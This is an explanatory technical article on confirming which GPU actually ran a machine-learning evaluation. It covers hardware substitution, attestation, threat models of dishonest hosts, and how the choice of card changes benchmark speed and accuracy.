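# Verifying which GPU ran a machine-learning evaluation: identity, memory and driver state

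## What an evaluation needs to know about its accelerator

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs are equally suited to the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Most machine-learning models now train and run on GPUs or similar chips, which are collectively called accelerators. Data-centre accelerators are expensive, so many people who work with models rent them from a cloud provider or a marketplace of smaller owners. The host is the owner together with its machine and software, and the tenant is the party that rents the accelerator.

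An evaluation tests a model and may yield an accuracy score on a fixed set of questions or a speed. Published results usually name the hardware, such as "one H100" (a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA). The tenant renting the GPU copies that name from the provider's order page or from a tool running on the provider's machine, and neither source is independent of the provider. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a tenant that has to judge whether the chip is the one advertised and whether the job has moved to another chip, without access to serial numbers, firmware state or privileged counters.

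A speed test measures the hardware as well as the model. A model generating text for a single user rereads its weights from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word), so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the H100 with the H200, a related chip with larger and faster memory, on the same language model. The H200 produced more tokens per second per chip at the same responsiveness.

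The chip can also affect accuracy, though less obviously. NVIDIA (2022) describes a component of the H100 that chooses, layer by layer, between 16-bit numbers and FP8, an 8-bit format that the older A100's matrix units do not support. One version of FP8 keeps only three bits for the fractional part, so it rounds coarsely. Software that picks the fastest available format will therefore do different arithmetic on the two cards. Even within one format, libraries tuned for different chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the sum because of rounding. This tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the rest of the answer diverges. NVIDIA states that its 8-bit method maintains accuracy, and averaging over thousands of questions will probably cancel out most of these divergences, so they matter more to someone trying to reproduce individual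 answers.

### The layers of a rented GPU

A GPU chip contains many copies of one compute unit, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). According to NVIDIA, the full design behind the H100 has 144 SMs, but the version for NVIDIA's SXM5 server boards has 132 and the version for a standard PCIe expansion slot has 114. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the chip in the same package and hold the model while it runs. Both versions have 80 GB, but the SXM5 version uses a newer and faster type. Two cards called "H100" can therefore differ by about a seventh in compute units and also in memory speed.

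Firmware starts and manages the GPU. The VBIOS, stored on the graphics board, carries the board's version and configuration, and small processors inside the GPU run further firmware. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced the start-up of an H100 by instrumenting NVIDIA's driver. They found that the driver sends several firmware images to the chip, where a security processor checks NVIDIA's digital signature before launching them. A host without NVIDIA's signing key therefore cannot run its own images, though Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host may still flash the VBIOS or load another firmware version.

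The driver connects the hardware to ordinary programs. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and communicates with the GPU directly. The rest is a set of libraries that programs load, including NVML, NVIDIA's management library. The nvidia-smi command gets the GPU's name, memory size and version numbers from NVML.

Control over the driver depends on the kind of rental. A container is a packaged set of programs that shares the host's kernel, so the kernel part of the driver belongs to the host. The cloud provider Modal tells customers that they can't inspect or change that part. The host also decides which GPUs the container can access. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for its container software describes a small program on the host that adds the chosen GPU devices to the container just before it starts.

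A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware that the host's hypervisor presents to it. The tenant is responsible for installing the GPU driver. NVIDIA lists this as a task for the virtual machine's owner, and Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* likewise assigns it to the customer. The tenant's control over the driver is limited, however, because the hypervisor can normally read and alter the virtual machine's memory, including the driver. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) prevents this because the processor encrypts its memory and isolates it from the host's software.

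| Layer | Who controls it in a container | Who controls it in a virtual machine with a whole GPU attached |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, SMs, HBM | NVIDIA designs them; the host picks the card | The same |
| Firmware | NVIDIA writes it; the host installs it | NVIDIA writes it; the host installs the VBIOS, and the tenant's driver loads other parts |
| Container software or hypervisor | Host | Host |
| Kernel part of the driver | Host | Tenant |
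| Driver libraries, including NVML | Host supplies them | Tenant |
| Evaluation program | Tenant | Tenant |

### Class, device and state

The entry "H100" in a table of results can stand for three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

A class claim concerns the model of chip. According to Modal's *GPU acceleration* guide, a customer who requests an H100 may get an H200 at the same price. Requesting "H100!" prevents the substitution, and the guide gives benchmarking as a reason to do so. The customer benefits from the substitution, but the speed measurement is still wrong. Counting compute units would not reveal the change, because the H200 that Alpay and Alpay measured has 132 SMs, the same number as the SXM5 version of the H100. Checking memory capacity would, because the H200 has 141 GB and the H100 has 80 GB.

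Suppose a provider moves a job overnight from one H100 to another of the same version. The class claim is still true, but the device claim, which concerns the individual chip, is now false. This matters even if the second card is just as good, because the tenant's checks on the first card, such as confirming that all its memory was present, don't apply to the second. If the second card runs hotter or has a fault, half of the results will come from a slower machine, and nothing in the record will show the change.

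A state claim concerns the GPU's configuration. An administrator can lower a GPU's power limit below its normal value, and under heavy load the card then reduces its clock speed to stay within the limit. The evaluation slows down, but the card's name, serial number and memory size don't change. State also includes the driver and VBIOS versions and any partitioning. An administrator can divide one H100 into as many as seven instances. State can vary even within a single laboratory, as it did when Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on one server, with one VBIOS version, under two releases of NVIDIA's driver.

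Driver state is the easiest of the three for a host to falsify, because the host can switch a setting back and forth between a check and the run it was supposed to cover. Readings from the card aren't conclusive either, since a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's own counters (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*).

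### Attestation

Attestation means giving a remote party evidence about a machine that the party can check without trusting the machine's owner. The usual terms come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 as RFC 9334. The machine, called the attester, produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself. A verifier compares this evidence with reference values, the readings expected from a machine in good order, and issues a result. The relying party bases its decision on that result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence.

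For a rented GPU, the attester is the card and the server around it. The verifier may be a program on the tenant's own computer or a service that the manufacturer runs. The relying party is whoever decides whether to believe the benchmark score, which could be the tenant or the operator of a public leaderboard.

RFC 9334 also divides the attester into a part that takes measurements and a part that is measured. The measured part must not be able to tamper with the measuring part. An nvidia-smi reading inside a rented container fails this condition, because the host supplies both the card and the software that describes it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes the common remedy, a "root of trust" such as a secret key in isolated memory, which signs a measurement so that a remote party can confirm where it came from. The paper adds that a remote party can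 time a computation and compare that time with a reference.

If the host edits a signed record on its way to the verifier, the signature no longer matches, so the verifier can detect the change. The signature does not show whether the reading was accurate when it was signed.

Nor does it prevent the host from storing a genuine record and presenting it again next month, after selling the card. Evidence therefore has to be fresh. The usual method is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the attester must include in what it signs. A correct reply proves that the signing took place after the verifier chose the number. Let *t*₀ be the time at which the verifier sends the nonce and *t*₁ the time at which it appraises the reply, both on its own clock. It accepts the evidence as fresh if

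*t*₁ − *t*₀ < *T*

for some threshold *T*. But the values inside may be much older than the signature. A server might read its power limit at start-up and sign the reading three hours later, and if the reply takes two seconds, it passes with a threshold of one minute. Birkholz and colleagues therefore add the age *a* of the reading at the moment of signing, so that the condition becomes

(*t*₁ − *t*₀) + *a* < *T*

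and the three-hour-old reading fails. The catch is that *a* comes from the attester, so the verifier has to trust the attester to report it correctly. They also concede that the machine's state may change immediately after the evidence is made, which is a serious gap for an evaluation that runs all night.

Evidence can be intact and fresh and still describe the wrong machine. For example, a host with one real H100 and fifty cheaper cards could relay every challenge to the H100, which would sign the nonce correctly and at once, while the tenant's evaluation ran on one of the cheaper cards. RFC 9334 requires a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off claims from a more trustworthy machine as their own. A benchmark also needs a secure association between the machine and the run that produced the score. Knowing that the signing card is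 a genuine H100 isn't enough, since any genuine H100 would pass. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

### The opponents

The value of evidence depends on who might be trying to defeat it. The mildest case is an honest mistake, such as a wrong label in an inventory, an automatic upgrade nobody noticed, or a power limit left over from the previous customer. Here the machine's own reports are good evidence because nobody has altered them, and the tenant mostly needs to compare them with the order.

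A dishonest host that controls the software might be a provider or reseller that bills for an expensive card and supplies a cheaper one. Gu and colleagues assume that such an adversary controls the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, and can reassign GPUs between virtual machines. In an ordinary container, it can replace NVML with a version that returns any name it chooses, and it can record and replay whatever passes through. Software control alone does not let it make a chip calculate faster than the silicon allows, or read a secret key that the hardware keeps inaccessible to software.

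A dishonest host with physical access can do all of this and also attack the hardware directly, for example by tapping the connection between the processor and the GPU or by moving cards between servers. Gu and colleagues include tampering with that connection in the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which combines encryption with signed attestation. They exclude opening the chip package to probe the HBM or the internal wiring, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The distinction between software control and physical access matters in practice because a reseller may administer servers it cannot physically reach, and physical attacks take equipment and time on site. Birkholz and colleagues observe that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust machines on its own premises and reject machines of the same model elsewhere.

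Trust in the server and trust in the GPU are also separate assumptions. Monfared and colleagues consider cases in which only the server is trustworthy, and one in which both may be modified and working together. They argue that conventional attestation fails in that last case, leaving only statistical signs from timed work.

Sometimes there is no tenant, as when a company runs a benchmark on its own machine and submits the score to a leaderboard or prints it in a paper. The untrusted party then has physical access from the start, and it also controls the evaluation program, which in a rental belongs to the tenant. On the hardware side, Birkholz and colleagues write that the owner of a device must often be unable to extract its signing keys, as with a mobile phone. A dishonest landlord wants a weak card to pass for a strong one, whereas a submitter who wants its software to look efficient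 has reason to use a stronger card than it declares, or several. A test that demands a minimum speed would catch the landlord but not the submitter, who can delay a fast machine's answers.

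## How rented accelerators come to be misreported

A published result can name the wrong hardware without anyone being dishonest. A provider may openly run a job on different hardware from what the customer requested, and the customer may then copy the name from the order. Modal's use of H200s for H100 requests is one example, and its current documentation describes two similar arrangements. A customer who requests a plain "A100" may get the 80 GB version instead of the 40 GB one at the same price, unless the request specifies "A100-40GB". Modal may also substitute the newer B300 for a B200, but only if the customer requests "B200+", and it bills either card as a B200.

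The defaults probably differ because of compatibility. The B300 needs version 13.1 or later of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so older software might fail on it. Programs written for the H100 also run on the H200, unless they make strict assumptions about memory capacity. A tenant will notice a crash but has no reason to check the hardware when a job finishes early without an error.

Scarcity gives providers a reason to substitute, because a provider that can fill H100 orders from two pools of cards keeps fewer customers waiting. *ShuntServe* (2026), a paper about running language models on mixed sets of GPUs, reports six days of monitoring Amazon's spot market for spare capacity. In one American region in March 2026, H100s suitable for a very large model were available 28.64% of the time, and B200s were never available.

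### What one label can cover

Modal rents its machines from larger cloud companies, so it has the same problem as its customers. *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) describes how Modal's engineers test those machines and compares an H100 SXM from one cloud with an H100 NVL, a variant that uses a PCIe connection, from another. On a matrix multiplication, the SXM card performed 678 trillion operations per second and the NVL card 405 trillion, or 40% fewer. The NVL machine was faster, however, at copying data from the server's main memory to the GPU (21.0 against 7.68 GiB per second). A results table that lists both cards only as "H100" leaves out a difference larger than many software improvements.

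The memory size on the label is ambiguous too. A gigabyte (GB) is 10⁹ bytes, and a gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more. The nvidia-smi tool counts in mebibytes (MiB), which are 2²⁰ bytes each. For an "80 GB" H100 it shows 81,559 MiB, and

81,559 × 2²⁰ bytes = 85.52 GB = 79.65 GiB.

The same card therefore has more than 80 GB but slightly less than 80 GiB. These figures come from *Why does an NVIDIA H100 80GB card offer 85.52 GB?*, a blog post by a Modal engineer. The post began with a customer who rented an L40S, nominally a 48 GB card, and saw 46,068 MiB in nvidia-smi. He suspected that Modal had kept 2 GB for itself, but 46,068 MiB is 48.3 GB. The exact number can also distinguish cards with the same label. An "80 GB" A100 shows 81,920 MiB, which is 361 MiB more than an H100.

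The system reserves some of this memory, so programs cannot use it, and the amount reserved varies between clouds. The engineer found 335 MiB reserved on an H100 from Oracle and 564 MiB on H100s from Google and Vultr, and could not explain the difference. Belotti and Chang likewise report that one cloud reserves 228 MiB more than the others. A tenant who insisted on an exact amount of free memory would therefore wrongly accuse honest providers.

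The device a tenant sees may also be only part of a card. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides a data-centre GPU in hardware, giving each instance its own compute units (SMs) and share of the memory. The smallest instance of an 80 GB H100 has about 10 GB of memory and roughly a seventh of the compute units. Virtual GPU software lets a hypervisor share one card among several virtual machines. In its time-sliced form, each machine has a fixed amount of memory but takes turns with the others on the compute units, so one tenant's speed depends on how busy the others are.

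A host can also limit memory purely in software. It places a library between the tenant's program and the driver, and the library rejects any request for memory above a quota. When the program queries the card's total memory, the library can return the quota instead of the true size.

A provider can legitimately rent out part of a GPU, and a tenant with a small model may prefer to pay for a fraction. Misreporting starts when someone shortens "a seventh of an H100" to "H100" in a listing or a results table. A 10 GB instance is easy to recognise because a large model will not fit. Time-slicing is harder to detect, since a short test may run at full speed while other tenants are idle, and the evaluation an hour later may run at half that speed.

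### Fake and relabelled hardware

The largest reported case of fraud involved io.net, a company that rents out GPUs supplied by many independent owners. In April 2024 its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to the network. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, the attackers wanted the rewards that io.net offered to suppliers. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that they hoped for an airdrop, a free distribution of the company's planned cryptocurrency token. Someone posing as many suppliers could hope to receive many shares. Sellers reportedly offered virtualised GPUs for this purpose, and attackers also used leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear in the network's public listing.

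The company spent several days blocking the fakes, which also disrupted genuine suppliers, and it announced a second rewards programme for May. Protos reports that the network had recently listed more than half a million nodes, and that io.net's tests verified 120,000. In one such test, described in the io.net news digest *Token and Reward Related News*, the team sent heavy workloads to suspected fakes and banned them when they failed to finish, since they had no processing power behind them. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, also mentions a proof-of-work check for finding counterfeit GPUs, similar to the timed tests that other marketplaces have adopted.

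The 1.8 million figure should be treated with caution because it comes from the company itself, at a time when critics were questioning its GPU counts, and it refers to attempted connections rather than rented cards. A fake GPU with no chip behind it cannot run a model, so an evaluation sent to it would fail instead of producing a wrong score. Still, the episode shows that people will forge GPUs in bulk when a network pays them for appearing to have GPUs.

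A cheaper card that works is more dangerous for an evaluation, and a provider can save money by supplying one. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers who buy access to a hosted model have no way to verify that it runs on, say, an H100. The paper mentions reports that some providers alter their models slightly to run on cheaper hardware. The customer then pays for the better hardware and may also get a worse model.

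The fraud can also happen before the card reaches the host. TweakTown's *Watch out for fake GPUs more than ever* covers two cases from January 2026. In one, a customer ordered an RTX 5080, a high-end gaming card, from Amazon and received a cheaper RTX 5060 Ti with switched labels. The two cards look alike apart from the power connector, but Windows would have identified the cheaper one once installed. In the other, a repair expert in China known as Brother Zhang opened a broken "RTX 4080" and found a chip used in the laptop version of the RTX 3060.

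Later forgeries were more elaborate. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) reports that Zhang bought a counterfeit RTX 4090 with a piece of plastic in place of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes another in which the forgers had soldered a dummy chip to the board and fitted an older type of memory. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* describes a third, in which someone had replaced the markings on an older GPU and its memory chips with engraved RTX 4090 markings. The repair technician admitted that he missed it at first.

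Most of these cards did not work at all, so they could not have spoiled an evaluation. The relabelled RTX 5060 Ti is the relevant case, since small owners rent out gaming cards and an owner who trusted the box could list it as an RTX 5080 in good faith. None of the reports concerns a data-centre accelerator in a cloud.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often clouds or marketplaces misreport their GPUs. The known cases come from company statements, journalists and repair shops. They cannot be used to calculate a rate because they leave out rentals in which nothing was wrong and any undetected fraud.

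### The effect on measured speed

The H200 substitution shows how large the error can be. Because a model serving one user rereads its weights for every token, weights of *W* bytes and a memory that delivers *B* bytes per second allow at most *B*/*W* tokens per second. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 16 GB. *ShuntServe* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3,350 GB per second, and Modal gives 4.8 TB per second for the H200. The limits are therefore

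H100: 3,350 / 16 ≈ 209 tokens per second

H200: 4,800 / 16 = 300 tokens per second.

The ratio is 4.8 / 3.35 ≈ 1.43, regardless of model size. Real programs fall short of both limits, but the ratio should roughly hold as long as memory is the bottleneck.

Suppose a developer measures the old version of a program on an H100 and the new version on an H200 without noticing the change. The new version will seem 43% faster even if the code is identical. If the new code is actually 10% slower, it will still seem about 29% faster (1.43 × 0.9 ≈ 1.29).

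Dividing the result by 1.43 afterwards does not reliably correct it. Reading a long prompt, or serving many users at once, depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, and the H200 has no more SMs than the SXM version of the H100. An evaluation usually mixes arithmetic-limited and bandwidth-limited work in unrecorded proportions. The H200's extra memory further complicates the correction, because serving software can use it to process more requests together. The safe remedy is to rerun the evaluation on the right card.

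### The effect on accuracy

Accuracy scores also change with the hardware, though by less predictable amounts. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They used 12 set-ups for each, combining two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so with exact arithmetic all 12 set-ups would have given identical answers.

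The researchers repeated this in three number formats. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, keeps 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

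| Number format | AIME'24 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to only two or three problems. The other three models had smaller standard deviations on AIME in BF16, from 1.7 to 4.6 points. But many published comparisons between models depend on differences of this size.

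Yuan and colleagues also show where the answers diverge. In one BF16 example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" and continued from there. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a near-tie like this one has many chances to occur.

The type of GPU does not explain all of the variation. On four L40S cards, the same model's AIME accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 13.47 points when only the batch size changed. That figure comes from only three runs, but it shows that batch size alone can change accuracy on a small benchmark as much as a change of card can. Yuan and colleagues compared the effects of the separate factors on accuracy and found no clear pattern.

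Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, separated the factors more carefully. A model with 4 billion parameters answered 2,244 questions on four GPUs from Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's. Moving between GPUs changed the grade, from right to wrong or the reverse, on 3.8% to 5.0% of the questions. Shuffling the order of the requests on one GPU changed 3.7% to 4.6% of the grades, and starting without the compiled code that the software normally keeps from earlier runs changed up to 4.7%. When the software was restarted with nothing else changed, the grades stayed almost exactly the same on three of the GPUs, but 2.7% changed on the fourth, a consumer card.

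Many of these changes cancel out. Suppose that a fraction *f* of *n* grades changes and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The number of correct answers then typically shifts by √(*fn*), and the score by

√(*fn*) / *n* = √(*f* / *n*).

With *f* = 0.05, the shift is about half a percentage point for *n* = 2,244 questions and about 4 points for 30. The formula agrees well with a separate experiment in which Ronan repeated an identical run and 8.3% of the grades changed. Ronan puts the resulting standard error at 0.4 points for 6,016 questions and 1.9 points for 250, and the formula gives 0.37 and 1.8.

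Serving software, the program that loads a model and answers requests, can affect accuracy scores much more than the GPU does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares six serving programs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using L40 GPUs. One model scored between 73.3% and 84.8% depending on the program, and another between 61.7% and 78.9%. Scores also changed between the L40 and the H100, but the differences between programs stayed much the same. An odd accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that the provider swapped the GPU.

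Part of the hardware effect comes from tensor cores, the GPU's matrix units. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that their order of addition and internal rounding are unspecified and vary between GPU generations. The paper's system, ReproFuse, avoids tensor cores and does the additions in its linear layers in FP32 on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, so results are identical to the last bit across GPU types. This gives up the H100's main advantage, and the cheaper L40S is faster on most layers when generating text with ReproFuse. A tenant who wants speed will probably keep the tensor cores and accept some variation.

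### Speed differences between cards of one model

Even when the label is right, two cards of the same model do not run at the same speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 18,800 hours of data from five large computing centres, covering over 90% of their GPUs. Within each centre the GPUs were nominally identical, yet performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. The slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU, a larger gap than that between an H100 and an H200 on memory-bound work.

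A newer study, *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), covers data-centre GPUs from the V100 to the H200. It timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's production clusters. Times for the same multiplication varied between GPUs by 1.64% to 14.04%. Over 1,000 runs of each multiplication on a single typical GPU, times varied by 0.98% to 6.46%. Repeating a test on one GPU therefore underestimates the differences between GPUs.

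Much of the variation comes from clock speed, which temperature limits can reduce just as power limits do. Chips from the same production line also differ slightly in quality. Golden and colleagues saw differences of 500 MHz in most runs and traced 76% of the changes in one test to a temperature limit set in software. Cooling can have a much larger effect. Belotti and Chang found that H100s start to slow in the mid-70s Celsius, and that one cloud's cards sometimes reached 94 °C, where they ran at about half of peak performance. A genuine SXM card that hot could be about as slow as an NVL card working normally, and a tenant who saw only the speed could not tell which it was.

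The rest of the server also affects performance. NVIDIA reports that clusters its partners build from identical systems routinely train models 8% to 12% more slowly than its reference design. It often traced the gap to small configuration choices, such as CPU power settings, that each slowed training by a few percent. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026), Hoffman and Smith, who manage GPU fleets at NVIDIA, contrast the uniform capacity that large clouds advertise with the varied hardware behind it.

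This spread limits what any speed test can detect. If accurately reported cards of one model differ in speed by 14%, a test has to tolerate a shortfall of about that size or it will reject some of them. A dishonest host with one of the faster cards could then lower the card's power limit, save electricity, and still pass.

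## What the machine's own software reports

The GPU's own software is the first place to look for a wrong card, because checking it takes seconds and is free. The nvidia-smi command can print more than a hundred readings for each GPU. Most come from NVML, a library that other programs can also use. In its nvidia-smi manual, NVIDIA recommends that tools meant to last call NVML directly, because a new driver may change the layout of the command's output.

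These readings are good evidence against an honest mistake, but a dishonest host can alter almost any of them. The kind of rental determines where the host can alter them.

### Which card it is

Several readings support the class claim. The product name can include the memory type. *Why does an NVIDIA H100 80GB card offer 85.52 GB?* reports the name "NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3" for an H100 from Oracle, which rules out the PCIe version because that version has older memory. The card also has two PCI codes, which the server reads when it looks for attached devices. The device ID identifies the vendor and model, and the subsystem ID identifies the particular board. The board part number comes from the InfoROM, a small permanent store of configuration and state data on the board.

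For the device claim, the tenant can read a serial number and a UUID, a long hexadecimal identifier. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the section of the NVML reference that lists these readings, describes both as globally unique. The serial number matches a tag on the board, so someone in the data centre can compare the two, but a board with two GPUs has only one serial number. Each GPU has its own UUID, but no printed label shows it, so a remote tenant can use it only to check whether today's GPU is the same one as yesterday's. Newer versions of NVML add a third identifier, the 64-bit Per Device Identifier.

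The GPU's index ("GPU 0") and its PCI bus address do not reliably identify a particular card. The index can change when the server restarts. The bus address refers to a position in the server, so a replacement card in the same slot may well have the same address.

The VBIOS and InfoROM image versions belong to the state claim, because many cards of the same model share them and an update changes them. NVML can also compute a checksum of the power and error-correction settings in the InfoROM. NVIDIA suggests using this checksum to check that two GPUs have the same configuration. That would help a tenant whose evaluation runs on eight cards, though the checksum may also change with the driver release.

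### How much memory it has

NVML divides memory into total, reserved, used and free. Total memory is the most useful for the class claim because it differs between most models, but it can change on the same card. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits so the hardware can repair single-bit errors and detect double-bit ones, and on some cards these bits take up several percent of the memory. This probably explains why the L40S reports 46,068 MiB instead of 49,152 MiB (48 GiB), a gap of 6.3%. If an administrator turned ECC off, the same card would report more total memory after the next restart.

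Some memory errors also reduce the total, because the GPU stops using the damaged part of its memory until somebody resets the GPU.

Inside a container, the reported memory total may be a limit set by an administrator rather than the GPU's physical memory, even when all the software is NVIDIA's own and works as intended. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log* for NVML, version 615 lets an administrator set a memory limit for a cgroup, a group of programs whose resources Linux can restrict. Memory queries from inside the group now take that limit into account.

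Memory use shows whether a tenant is sharing the GPU. The Modal engineer's post includes a reading from an H100 with 74,624 MiB in use and 6,601 MiB free. If a tenant saw those figures on a newly rented card before loading anything, another program would be using about nine-tenths of the memory.

### What condition it is in

The driver version is the version of the driver's kernel module. The CUDA version that nvidia-smi prints beside it is the newest one the driver supports. NVIDIA says this is usually, but not always, the version installed. A program may also bring its own CUDA libraries, and the tenant has to get their versions from the program itself.

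MIG mode shows whether the host has divided the card into instances. MIG mode and ECC each have a current value and a pending value, which takes effect at a later restart or reset. A record should include both values, because a server that restarts during a long evaluation may come back with different settings.

NVML reports the current and maximum clock speeds. It also reports the default power limit, which the card starts with, and the enforced limit, which is the lowest limit now in force. An enforced limit below the default is a simple sign that somebody has restricted the card. Changing the power limit or fixing the clock speed requires administrator rights on the machine.

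When a GPU runs below the requested clock speed, NVML can give the reason. The main ones are:

- a software power cap, when the card has reached its power limit;
- software thermal slowdown, when the card is above its maximum operating temperature;
- hardware thermal slowdown, a stronger response that cuts the clocks by half or more;
- a power brake, which a signal from outside the GPU triggers, for example from the server's power supply;
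- sync boost, which holds a group of GPUs to the speed of the slowest.

The last of these can slow a healthy card because of a fault in its neighbour, which the tenant may not even be renting.

Utilisation is the percentage of a short period, at most one second, during which at least one program was running on the GPU. It doesn't measure how much of the GPU was in use. A reading of 100% can come from a small program that keeps a few SMs busy or from two tenants sharing the card.

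### What a container or virtual machine hides

A container normally has its own list of processes, so nvidia-smi run inside one usually cannot show other tenants' programs. The GPU memory those programs use still counts as used, so the memory reading is a better way to detect other tenants than the process list.

A tenant with a MIG instance sees less of the card. The table lists some of the restrictions in NVIDIA's reference.

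| Reading | Claim it supports | With a MIG instance |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Class | The instance has a name of its own |
| UUID | Device | The instance has its own UUID, which lasts only as long as the instance |
| Total memory | Class | The figure for the whole card requires extra privileges |
| Number of cores | Class | Not available through the usual query |
| Utilisation | State | Not available |
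| Repaired memory rows | State | Not available |

A virtual GPU is harder to recognise. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, a guide for an open-source cloud platform, explains that a virtual machine sees its share of the physical GPU as a GPU of its own. NVML cannot measure PCIe traffic in such a machine or list the slowdown reasons that the card supports. Missing readings are only weak evidence that the GPU is virtual, because nvidia-smi prints "N/A" for anything a device doesn't support.

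When a virtual machine has a whole GPU attached, little is missing from what its software can report. Docker describes one such arrangement, in which Linux detaches the GPU from the host's driver and assigns it directly to the virtual machine. Software inside the virtual machine then controls the GPU directly.

### The path of one query

When a tenant uses nvidia-smi to look up the board part number, the command calls a function in NVML. In a container, the host normally supplies both nvidia-smi and NVML, so it can change the answer before the query leaves the container.

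NVML then reaches the kernel part of the driver through a system call, a request from a program to the operating system, on a special file that represents the GPU. A design document from gVisor, a system that isolates containers from the host's kernel, notes that most control requests to the driver take this form. When a container runs in gVisor, the *GPU Support* guide explains, gVisor's own software receives the call, copies the parameters, and makes a second call to the host's driver. It passes requests on with minimal intervention and doesn't imitate the driver. But the host runs this software too, which gives a dishonest operator another place to alter the reply.

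The kernel part of the driver receives the request next. In a container, the host can change that part of the driver directly. In a virtual machine, the host would have to alter the answer through the hypervisor, which a confidential virtual machine prevents.

The driver may return a value it stored at start-up, or it may query the firmware on the GPU. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a small management processor called the GSP, which does part of the driver's work, and NVML can report its firmware version. Because this firmware must carry NVIDIA's signature, the host can easily replace it only with another genuine version.

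The part number is stored in the InfoROM rather than fixed in the silicon, so anyone able to rewrite the InfoROM could change it while all the software above it worked correctly. NVML has a function that reads the InfoROM and verifies its checksums. This detects accidental damage but doesn't prove who wrote the data, because a checksum involves no secret key.

The answer then returns by the same route. Nothing in it allows the tenant to detect a change along the way.

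### Why an unsigned identifier is only the host's word

NVIDIA calls a GPU's UUID "immutable", but that describes how NVIDIA's own software behaves and doesn't cover a host that has replaced the software. Every tenant who rents the card can read its UUID, and a host can present the same string from a different machine. Inside an ordinary container, the UUID is therefore a claim by the host, much like the GPU name on the order page.

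The same holds for changing values such as power and utilisation. A researcher seeking a grant on the website Manifund describes a program that uses NVML logs to distinguish training from other work. The researcher concedes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries, or in any operating system running beside the job, could let someone insert false readings, and requests money for thermal cameras, microphones and magnetic sensors, which measure the machine from outside.

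Collecting more fields seems like a remedy, since ten matching readings look more convincing than one. Whether they are depends on where they come from. Suppose that a genuine H100 always matches, and that a dishonest host has a probability *q* of getting any one field right. If it had to forge *k* fields independently, all of them would match with probability *q*ᵏ, and a full match would multiply the odds in favour of an honest host by

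1 / *q*ᵏ.

With *q* = 1/2, ten independent fields multiply the odds by 1,024. But if all ten come from one altered library, the library either contains a complete H100 profile or it doesn't, so the ten fields match together with probability *q*. The odds then only double, as they would with a single reading.

Real hosts fall between these extremes, because a careless forger may change the card's name but forget its memory size. Comparing fields is worth the small effort because it will catch clumsy fraud. It also works well against honest mistakes, since a wrong label in an inventory doesn't change what the card reports.

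Readings are somewhat harder to fake in a virtual machine with a whole GPU, because a dishonest host can no longer simply supply a false NVML. It would have to interfere through the hypervisor or the board, which takes more skill. An opponent with physical access can also alter what the board stores. Either opponent could still falsify any of these readings.

### A preflight record for one H100

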